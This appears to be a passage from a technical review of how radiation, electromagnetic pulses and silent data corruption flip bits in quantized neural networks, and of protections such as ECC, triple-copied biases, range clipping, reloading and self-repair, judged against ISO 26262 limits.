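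The program kept running at its usual speed, and the system log, power readings and a memory test showed nothing unusual. Only a comparison with the correct labels revealed the fault. It lasted until the scheduled reload, so nobody knows how long it would have continued.

The test produced 42 wrong answers, but they came from only two separate events. Seven other events stopped the program. Memon and colleagues recommend counting each event once, when it starts, because counting every wrong "bird" answer would inflate the error rate 39-fold. All nine events occurred with the wider of two beams, which also covered the board's main memory. That memory had no ECC, but the test does not prove it was responsible, because the wide-beam runs came last, after the board had already absorbed radiation.

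*Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) found a similar pattern in a spiking network, which computes with brief pulses instead of ordinary activations. Its accuracy stayed stable in runs of about 20 minutes but dropped abruptly in two of six runs that lasted about four hours.

Google tested its Trillium TPU, a data-centre accelerator, with 67-MeV protons to assess it for use in orbit. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports that the logic and on-chip memory were the most sensitive parts and mostly produced silent errors. One silent error occurred for every 14 to 20 rad of dose. The planned orbit would deliver about 150 rad per year, so each chip would have about nine silent errors a year.

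Google converts this to about one failure per three million inferences, assuming one inference per second. The conversion assumes that each error makes only one answer wrong. The tests stopped at the first significant error, so they could not show whether a fault would persist like the one that produced 39 birds. The network tested was a transformer, not an image classifier.

There is less public evidence on smaller chips. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026) notes that Intel's Myriad 2 has already been used in orbit to screen satellite images for clouds. The European Space Agency is assessing the radiation tolerance of Google's Coral Edge TPU, which runs INT8 networks.

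### Do real strikes look like single flips?

Most upsets in memory change a single bit. In the Xilinx chip's configuration memory, about 94% to 96% did. But one rare strike overwrote nearly a whole memory block with two repeated values. It changed about 10,500 bits, about as many as all 10,118 ordinary upsets in the same test combined. If that block had held weights, thousands of them would have been wrong at once.

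A single particle striking processor logic often corrupts several results. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues exposed two generations of NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) to neutrons while the GPUs multiplied matrices and ran floating-point networks (*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, 2022). In most cases, one strike corrupted more than one element of the output matrix. The errors formed lines, rectangular blocks or scattered patterns. The blocks came from faults in scheduling or synchronization, which affect many parallel calculations at once.

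The researchers then tried to reproduce these errors in software by injecting faults into YOLOv3, an object detector, in four ways: flipping one bit, replacing one value with a random one, and replacing a value in each of 32 parallel threads with either random numbers or zeros. A mixture of all four produced a share of harmful errors close to that seen in the beam. Single-bit flips alone understated this share by a factor of 3.5 with 16-bit numbers and 8.7 with 32-bit numbers. The gate-level simulations by Tung and colleagues, in which single-bit flips were also a minority, are consistent with this result.

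These factors may be smaller in INT8, which the study did not test, because the quantization range limits how large a random value can be. But lower precision would not remove the problem of one strike corrupting multiple values, because the number corrupted depends on the processor.

ECC mainly removed harmless errors. On the older GPU, 8% of silent errors changed a detection in YOLOv1 with ECC off, compared with 61% of those remaining with it on. In Faster R-CNN, another object detector, the share rose from 5% to 25%. ECC repairs isolated flips in memory, which these networks usually tolerate, but it does not cover the scheduling and arithmetic circuits. It also made crashes up to 30% more frequent, because the GPU stops when ECC detects an error it cannot correct.

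### Electromagnetic pulses in a memory chip

A brief magnetic pulse near a chip induces currents in its wiring, which can change stored bits. Attackers can use such pulses, and researchers use them as a cheaper substitute for a radiation beam, although the pulses don't reproduce natural failure rates.

Breier and colleagues used this method to compare number formats on real memory. They divided the weights of four ImageNet classifiers into 4-megabyte segments, stored one segment at a time in a memory chip without ECC, and applied one pulse. They put the damaged segment back into the network and ran the network on an ordinary GPU. The pulse changed 6% to 7.5% of the bits on average in every format, so differences in accuracy came from how the flipped bits affected each format.

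Almost all the floating-point networks fell to chance accuracy. The integer networks did better, but only when the damage was away from the first layers. The table gives accuracy after one pulse, by the position of the damaged segment.

| Network and format | Segments | No pulse | First layers | Middle | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, INT8 | 3 | 68.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-34, INT8 | 6 | 72.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 53.1% |
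| ResNet-50, INT8 | 7 | 75.2% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50, INT4 | 4 | 74.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 22.2% |
| VGG-11, INT8 | 32 | 68.2% | 0.2% | 68.1% | 54.1% |
| VGG-11, INT4 | 16 | 68.2% | 0.1% | 65.0% | 20.2% |
| VGG-11, FP16 | 64 | 68.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 62.8% |
| VGG-11, FP32 | 127 | 68.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The floating-point networks failed because about 1.3% of the FP32 weights in a damaged segment became invalid numbers, and any sum that includes an invalid number is also invalid. In a fully connected network, one invalid output therefore makes every output of the next layer invalid. FP32 failed even though its segments contain only a quarter as many weights as INT8 segments, which strengthens the evidence that integers are safer.

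The fault pattern was also less harmful to INT8 than to INT4. The pulse overwrote long runs of bytes rather than flipping bits at random, and about half of the damaged INT8 bytes became 11111110 or 11111111. In two's complement these are −2 and −1, which are almost zero on a scale that runs to 127, although Breier and colleagues describe them as maximum values. Much of the damage therefore resembled removing weights, which networks tolerate better than large errors. In INT4, where the scale runs only to 7, −2 is a much larger error, which may be one reason INT4 did worse.

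Segment size also explains part of INT4's disadvantage, since a 4-megabyte segment holds twice as many 4-bit weights as 8-bit weights. It does not explain the gap in the last layers of ResNet-50, where accuracy was 49.1% with INT8 and 22.2% with INT4. If the researchers cut the segments in order, the last segment is a remainder with about 0.4 million weights in both formats.

The small leftover segments also make layers harder to compare. By the same calculation, the last INT8 segment holds about 3.3 megabytes in ResNet-18 but only 0.8 in ResNet-34 and 0.4 in ResNet-50. ResNet-18 may have done worst in that segment because the pulse damaged far more of its weights.

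### Why larger networks did better under pulses

Breier and colleagues conclude that larger integer networks resist electromagnetic pulses better, but the evidence comes mainly from VGG-11. When the pulse hit the first or middle layers, the accuracy of all three ResNets fell to about 5% or less, with no steady improvement from the smallest to the largest.

VGG-11 has an advantage because every pulse damages a region of the same size. About 2.5 million bits change in a full INT8 segment, which is 2.7% of the weight bits in ResNet-18 but 0.24% of those in VGG-11. In Ares, by contrast, the largest network received the most flips at the same bit error rate and failed first. The undervolted FPGA boards, on which ResNet50 and Inception were the most vulnerable, had errors in their arithmetic circuits rather than in a limited region of memory.

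The location of VGG-11's extra weights matters too. One fully connected layer occupies 98 megabytes, and a segment covers about 4% of it. Since the pulse damaged about 15% of the bytes in a segment, only about 0.6% of the layer's weights changed. The early convolutions, which reuse their weights across the image, all fit in the first segment, where the same pulse reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing.

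A larger network therefore has an advantage if the disturbance affects a fixed area of memory and is likely to land in a tolerant layer. It loses that advantage if every memory cell is equally likely to fail, because errors then reach its early layers too. Breier and colleagues also cite an earlier pulse experiment on INT8 networks for CIFAR-10, in which lightweight models lost up to 40% of their accuracy and larger ones did better.

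### Pulses on a complete accelerator

An electromagnetic pulse on a working accelerator can also disturb its instructions and control circuits. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) tested a small USB accelerator running three of the same network architectures. They applied one pulse per trial at a sensitive spot, either during inference or while the device was idle with the network already loaded, and measured accuracy on 512 ImageNet images. Each table row covers 256 trials.

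| Network and time of pulse | No change | Small change | Collapse until reload | Device stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, during inference | 57% | 0.4% | 24% | 19% |
| ResNet-50, during inference | 48% | 3% | 31% | 19% |
| VGG-11, during inference | 25% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| ResNet-18, while idle | 68% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| ResNet-50, while idle | 54% | 0% | 27% | 20% |
| VGG-11, while idle | 36% | 23% | 29% | 12% |

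VGG-11 was the most tolerant network in the memory experiment but the least likely to be unaffected by a pulse. Its larger size did not protect it when the pulse could hit the whole processor. However, its accuracy more often fell only partway, and Kučerák and colleagues suggest that its wide fully connected layers absorb some of the damage.

After a collapse, accuracy stayed below 5% until the researchers reloaded the network. The device still returned results normally and gave no error signal. In 12 of 22 collapses examined in detail, ResNet-50 assigned every image to the same class, much like the FPGA that kept outputting "bird". In the other ten, the scores looked normal and the predictions still spanned about 350 classes, but only 23% of them matched the network's predictions after reloading.

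The collapses while the device was idle show that the pulse changed something stored, which could have been weights, instructions or settings such as scales. The device offers no way to check which. The timing of the pulses was also too imprecise to target one layer. All the results come from one device, at a spot chosen for its sensitivity, so the percentages can be used to compare networks but not to predict failure rates in use.

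### Silent errors in large fleets

Large operators see silent data corruption in normal use, without a beam or a pulse. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) summarizes an analysis by Meta, which found that about one machine in 1,000 was affected. It also gives an expected rate of one event every one to two weeks in large AI training runs. These figures are second-hand, and they come without the number of chips or hours needed to calculate a FIT rate.

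Some of these errors probably come from cosmic rays. Protons of about 64 MeV approximate atmospheric neutrons well, so Google's proton test can give a rough estimate of the error rate at ground level. The cross-section it measured, 6 to 9 × 10⁻⁹ cm² per chip, corresponds to about 100 FIT, or one silent error every six weeks among 10,000 chips. These errors would be spread across the fleet and rarely hit the same chip twice.

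Operators also find machines that repeatedly produce wrong results. Amazon researchers, in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, attribute some cases to ageing and hidden manufacturing defects, which can make a healthy machine start to fail during a long job. The errors may appear only under certain conditions, such as a particular temperature, and finding the faulty machine usually takes extensive diagnosis. ECC covers some memories, but other parts of the chip have no protection.

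Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, compared the results of training language models on healthy machines and on such machines, which a cloud operator's automated checks had removed from service. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied defective GPUs in production training at ByteDance. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent corruption among the problems Meta had to solve when it added AMD GPUs to its fleet.

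This evidence cannot yet show which layers of an image classifier fail first. The recent studies cover language model training, mostly in floating point, where a wrong value can enter the weights and affect all later training. An INT8 classifier has fixed weights and a much narrower numerical range. Fleet reports give the number of affected machines or incidents, not of flipped bits, and operators look for the faulty chip to remove it. To rank layers, operators would have to run the same classifiers on those chips and record where the first wrong value appears.

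## What to protect when hardware is unreliable

Every protection against bit flips uses extra memory, time or energy, so a designer starts by drawing up an error budget, comparing the flips the hardware will cause with the accuracy loss the application can accept. The budget shows which part of the network needs protection first and how strong that protection must be.

### An error budget for one network

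The budget depends on how often each bit flips, how long the device runs before it reloads its weights, and how much accuracy loss is acceptable. If flips accumulate steadily, the bit error rate (BER) just before a reload is the daily flip rate per bit multiplied by the number of days since the last reload.

Suppose the INT8 ResNet-18 from the bias experiments runs on a satellite where one bit in a million flips each day, and it may lose at most 0.5 points of average accuracy before each reload. The network has 90 million parameter bits, including 180,000 in 32-bit biases. Based on the earlier results, a weight flip lowers accuracy by about 0.006 points on average. A bias flip lowers it by about 37.5 points on average, if half of these flips lower it by 75 points and the rest have no effect.

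| | Weights | Biases |
|---|---|---|
| Expected flips per day | 90 | 0.18 |
| Average loss per flip | 0.006 points | 37.5 points |
| Average loss after one day | 0.54 points | 6.75 points |
| Time until the loss reaches 0.5 points | 22 hours | 1.8 hours |

Without protection, bit flips in the weights and biases together use up the budget in about 1 hour and 40 minutes. Protecting only the biases, which are 0.2% of the bits, extends this to 22 hours. These times are approximate because the weight and bias results come from different image sets and the loss may not be exactly proportional to the number of flips.

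Reloading does not help if the errors come from weak memory cells at low voltage, because the same cells fail again. The designer instead compares the BER at the chosen voltage with the BER the network tolerates. If the first is higher, the designer can raise the voltage or make the network more tolerant through fault-aware training.

### Triple copies of biases and scales

Abumandour protected the 32-bit parameters of INT8 networks by storing three copies of each. During inference, the program compares the copies, uses the value that at least two of them share, and overwrites any copy that differs. The two extra copies enlarge the model by 0.8% for ResNet-50 and by 8.2% for DS-CNN, the speech network with an unusually large share of biases. On a simulated low-power processor, comparing the copies increased running time by 0.3% on average and 1.36% at most.

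The table gives the share of 1,000 trials in which 32 random flips in these parameters reduced accuracy by at least a tenth of its original value. When there were three copies of the parameters, the flips could hit any copy.

| Network | One copy | Three copies |
|---|---|---|
| DS-CNN | 100% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-8 | 100% | 0.4% |
| DenseNet121 | 99.0% | 0.7% |
| MobileNetV1 | 89.8% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | 52.8% | 0% |

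The vote gives a wrong bit only if the same bit flips in two copies, which has a probability of about 3p² at a BER of p. Among the 180,000 bias bits in the satellite example, the expected number of wrong bits after the vote is 0.005 at a BER of 0.01% but 54 at a BER of 1%. Three copies are enough for occasional particle strikes but not for memory with a BER of 1%. They also protect less well if one fault can reach all three, so the copies should be stored in different memory arrays.

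The same vote can protect scales and zero points, which need little space even when every channel has its own scale. It doesn't protect against faults in weights, arithmetic circuits or program code. Abumandour and colleagues point out that most defences, by contrast, cover only the weights, including a form of ECC that stores its check bits inside the weights and leaves the 32-bit biases exposed.

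### When ordinary ECC stops working

The usual error-correcting code for memory, SECDED (single-error correction, double-error detection), adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, an overhead of 12.5%. It corrects one wrong bit per word and detects two. If three bits are wrong, the decoder may treat the pattern as a single error and flip a fourth bit.

The chance of two or more errors in a 64-bit word is 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴ − 64p(1 − p)⁶³. The table applies this formula to a network with 25 megabytes of weights, or 3.1 million words.

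| BER | Words with two or more errors | Number of such words in the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0000002% | 0.006 |
| 0.01% | 0.002% | 63 |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 6,000 |
| 1% | 13.5% | 421,000 |

At a BER of 0.01%, SECDED repairs nearly all of the 20,000 wrong bits. At 1%, almost half of the wrong bits share a word with another one, and SECDED can correct only one error per word, so it repairs only about half of them. The check bits can flip too, which raises the share of uncorrectable words to 16%. A code that corrects two errors per word would still fail in 2.7% of words at this rate, and its circuits take up about four times the area.

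In the satellite example, SECDED on the weights and three copies of each bias would extend the reload interval from 22 hours to about three months, if flips are independent. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar estimate for 8 megabytes of on-chip memory at ground level. The expected failure rate is 64,000 per billion hours (64,000 FIT), or one every 1.8 years, without ECC and 0.004 FIT with SECDED. The paper's assumed flip rate is more than 60 times the rate Agiakatsikas and colleagues measured on a Xilinx chip, so the 64,000 FIT estimate may be too high.

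One particle can also flip several neighbouring cells. In a simulated memory with an ordinary layout, SECDED corrected 52% of two-bit upsets and only 2% of eight-bit upsets. SECDED corrected all of them when Mubarik and colleagues assigned neighbouring cells to different words. This layout, called interleaving, changes only the wiring.

ECC on memory also misses errors in arithmetic and control circuits, as the neutron tests on graphics processors showed.

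### Stronger protection for the upper bits

SECDED protects the lowest bit of a number as strongly as the highest. Mubarik and colleagues instead propose SECDED for the sign and exponent of each floating-point number, single-error correction for the upper bits of the fraction, and no protection for its lowest bits.

To find out how many bits can go unprotected, researchers flipped one bit position at a time in 16 models and recorded the highest position where flips did almost no harm. In the strictest tests, they flipped the bit being tested in every value of the targeted array. ResNet-50 lost at most one point of accuracy from errors in any of the lowest 11 bits of an FP16 number or the lowest 8 bits of a BF16 number. Image-generating models were the most sensitive, so they set the general limits of 6 unprotected bits in FP16, 4 in BF16 and 15 in FP32.

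The resulting error-correction circuit is 27.8% smaller than one for uniform SECDED. Storing the less important bits in a separate, lower-voltage part of the memory cuts the energy of reading BF16 numbers by about 17% but enlarges the memory by 4%. In a test with a bit error rate of 0.1% in the unprotected bits and 0.00001% in the protected ones, a BF16 ResNet-50 kept its accuracy of 81.25%. The energy and area figures come from circuit synthesis and memory models because nobody has built the chip.

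All of these tests used floating-point models. The scheme applies only to values that the network computes, so weights and inputs keep full ECC. Mubarik and colleagues also exclude 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, which have too few fraction bits to leave any unprotected.

INT8 has no exponent, but the lower four bits of a weight still cause only 1/257 of the expected squared error from bit flips. If the upper four bits never fail, a 1% BER in the lower four causes about the same expected squared error as a 0.004% BER across all eight. Protecting only the upper halves of 16 weights with one SECDED word adds 8 check bits per 128 weight bits, or 6.25%, which is half the usual overhead.

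Two sets of experiments support protecting only the high-order bits in integer formats. The light error correction tested by Rahaman and colleagues covered only the upper four bits of INT8 weights, yet it prevented most of the damage at a BER of 1%. Debnath and colleagues corrupted 10% of the values in their 16-bit fixed-point networks. Average accuracy stayed at 80.4% when they flipped one of the lowest four bits in each of these values, but fell to 46.4% when they flipped the sign bit. The lowest four bits of a 16-bit number matter far less than the lowest four of an 8-bit one, so this second result doesn't show how many bits can be left unprotected in INT8.

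Splitting the bits this way weakens detection of double errors. In the code designed by Mubarik and colleagues, two errors in sign or exponent bits can look like one error in the fraction, and the decoder then changes a fraction bit that was correct. Two independent flips rarely coincide like this, but if one bit is already stuck at the wrong value, a single flip can cause the same failure. Adding a check bit restores detection of double errors.

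### Clipping activations to their normal range

Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) describe Ranger, a protection against faults in arithmetic, in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*. Before deployment, they run about a fifth of the training images through the network and record the largest and smallest output of each activation function. During inference, Ranger replaces any value outside these bounds with the nearest bound. It applies the same bounds to a pooling layer that follows the activation function, because pooling cannot produce a value larger than its inputs.

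In tests on six image classifiers using 32-bit fixed-point numbers, Ranger reduced the share of bit flips that changed the label from 14.9% to 0.44%. Each test flipped one random bit in the output of a random operation. When several bits flipped at once, the share of changed labels fell from 47.6% to 0.87%. Ranger increased the number of calculations by 0.53% on average and did not lower accuracy when no bits flipped. The tests used only ten images per network, excluded the final layer, and assumed that error-correcting code (ECC) protected the memory.

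Chen and colleagues expected Ranger to work with 8-bit numbers too, but did not test them. Abumandour and colleagues later added it to six INT8 networks and flipped up to 32 bits in their 32-bit parameters. The networks fell to chance accuracy as often as they did without Ranger. In 91% of the activation layers, Ranger's bounds were identical to the limits of the INT8 range, so no value could exceed them. Stricter bounds for each channel helped only ResNet50, where the share of trials that ended at chance accuracy fell from 89.8% to 66.5%.

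An INT8 activation stays within the 8-bit range even after a bit flip, so choosing a tight quantization range can help more than adding a separate clipping step.

### Repeating or moving the fragile layers

If range restriction adds little, arithmetic faults in an INT8 network need another remedy. Chen and colleagues compare several, using published results, their own measurements and estimates.

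| Protection | Harmful faults it handles | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Run everything three times and take a vote | 100% | 200% |
| Look for unusual values and rerun | 99.5% | 74% |
| Repeat only the most vulnerable calculations | About 60% | 30% |
| Checksums on convolutions | 30% | Less than 8% |

Some systems don't have time for the most thorough protection, such as repeating every calculation. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must process an image every 33 milliseconds with an object detector that takes 25.5. Protection can therefore add less than 30% to the detector's running time, unless the car has spare hardware to run the repeated calculations in parallel. Repeating a calculation on the same circuit also fails if the circuit has a stuck bit, because both runs then contain the same error.

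The final layer is a good candidate for repeated computation, because it is fragile but accounts for only 0.0047% of the values in VGG16. Early convolutions are often just as fragile but take up much more of the computation. They hold few weights, so a designer can protect those weights with stronger ECC with little overhead, and repeat the layers' arithmetic only if there is time.

Debnath and colleagues instead divide the network's layers between two accelerators. Their method uses the accuracy loss they measured for each layer to search for a division that balances speed, energy and expected accuracy loss. Compared with a division chosen only for speed and energy, it moved one or two of the most fragile layers to the other accelerator.

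When 10% of the values contained a flipped bit, the new division raised average accuracy across five networks from 47.5% to 57.3%. ResNet18 improved from 64.0% to 79.7%, but AlexNet only from 13.5% to 17.2%. On average, the method took 2.4% more time and used 3.3% more energy. At a 1% fault rate, accuracy rose by only 0.5 to 1.3 points, so the method helps mainly on very unreliable hardware.

Moving a layer to another device helps only if that device corrupts the layer's values less often. Debnath and colleagues describe their fault model as independent of the accelerator's architecture, and they only simulated the devices. A designer should measure the fault rate of each real device before relying on these gains. The method also does not cover permanent failures, where the remedy is spare or replacement hardware.

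### Reloading and self-repair

Reloading the network from reliable storage removes every accumulated flip in the data it replaces. Reloading the whole file repairs biases, scales and program code as well as weights. Reloading 25 megabytes at 100 megabytes per second takes a quarter of a second. The device can also compute a checksum of the working copy at short intervals and reload only when the checksum differs from the original.

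Reloading cannot correct a wrong output the device has already produced. A checksum also misses faulty multipliers, because the stored data is correct. The device can detect these faults by regularly classifying a few test images and comparing the scores with stored ones. This test would probably have caught the fault in the FPGA that kept outputting "bird".

Frequent correction helps more when combined with ECC. The number of words with two errors grows with the square of the time since the last correction, so halving the time between corrections cuts that number to a quarter.

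*A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* describes a way to repair INT8 weights without a second copy. Training forces each row of weights to follow a combination of at most 32 fixed wave patterns, which the device can recalculate at any time. The repair then works as follows:

1. Approximate the stored row with the wave patterns.
2. For each weight, square the gap between the stored and approximated values, and divide by the square of the largest value in the row.
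3. If the highest score in the row is above 0.18 and more than twice the row's average, treat the row as damaged.
4. In a damaged row, set aside weights that score above about 0.35, approximate the row again from the others, and use the result to fill the gaps.

A score of 0.35 corresponds to a gap of about 59% of the largest value in the row, so the method mainly repairs flips in the top one or two bits. It repairs activations in a similar way, which can reduce the effect of a damaged bias.

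In six tests, the method roughly doubled the median time the device could run between reloads. It increased that time by a factor of 2.04 when a 5% increase in error was acceptable and 1.96 when a 50% increase was acceptable. SECDED increased it by factors of 1.62 and 1.07, respectively.

The simulated faults put SECDED at a disadvantage because a third of the strikes flipped several adjacent bits, up to 256, and SECDED cannot repair such a burst within one word. On the Xilinx chip, by contrast, most upsets changed a single bit, and interleaving would spread most of the others over several words. The tests also used small fully connected networks that predict numbers, and the scales were assumed safe. Self-repair is therefore a promising addition for cheap satellites without ECC, but its benefit for image classifiers is unknown.

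### Why average accuracy is a poor safety criterion

All of these protections can raise average accuracy and still leave dangerous failures. For example, if a traffic-sign classifier is 99% accurate and stop signs make up 2% of the test images, a flip in an output bias could prevent the network from ever choosing "stop" while lowering average accuracy only to about 97%. Another fault could lower accuracy by the same two points evenly across all signs, and the network would then miss only about one stop sign in 33.

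Average accuracy can also hide rare failures. At ground level, the ResNet-18 from the satellite example would have one bit flip in its parameters about every 80 years. A million such devices would have about 12,000 flips a year, around 25 of them in biases. If half of those bias flips each lowered accuracy by 75 points, a dozen devices a year would become almost useless until their next reload, while average accuracy across the fleet would fall by less than 0.001 points.

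A safety test should report the accuracy for each class, the share of fault patterns that cause a severe accuracy loss, and how long the loss lasts. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one pattern in 1,000 causes a severe loss, a researcher needs to test about 3,000 random patterns and find no severe losses. Experiments in this field commonly use 50 or 100 patterns, which is too few to support that claim.

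The duration of an error matters because later images can outweigh a single mistake. A camera system that processes 30 images per second can discard one wrong label if the labels before and after it agree. This doesn't work if a bit flip in a bias causes the same error in every image.

### What ISO 26262 requires

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, sets limits on dangerous failures per hour instead of on accuracy. It assigns each hazard a level from ASIL A to ASIL D, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well people can avoid the harm. Chen and colleagues cite its limit of 10 FIT, which applies to ASIL D, the strictest level. This limit covers all the random hardware failures that could violate one safety goal, so the classifier's chip can use only part of it.

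A neural network can exceed this limit even at sea level. In the neutron-beam test of ResNet-50 on an FPGA, wrong labels corresponded to 11 FIT and crashes to another 21. At the flip rate measured for that chip's memory, 25 megabytes of unprotected weights would have 3,150 flips per billion hours. Even if nothing else in the system failed, it would stay below 10 FIT only if fewer than one in 315 of those flips were dangerous.

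Some wrong labels are not dangerous failures, and detecting an error can be as valuable as correcting it. If ECC finds an error it cannot repair, the car can reload the network or switch to a backup system in time. This favours protections that report errors over ones that only make the network more tolerant of them.

For ASIL D, the standard also requires that at least 99% of the safety-related hardware's failure rate come from faults that cannot violate the safety goal on their own, because they are harmless or a safety mechanism handles them. A separate target of 90% concerns latent faults, which stay unnoticed until a second fault makes them dangerous. For example, a broken voting circuit causes no error until a bias flips. The device can test the circuit at start-up by deliberately corrupting one copy of a bias and confirming that the vote restores it.
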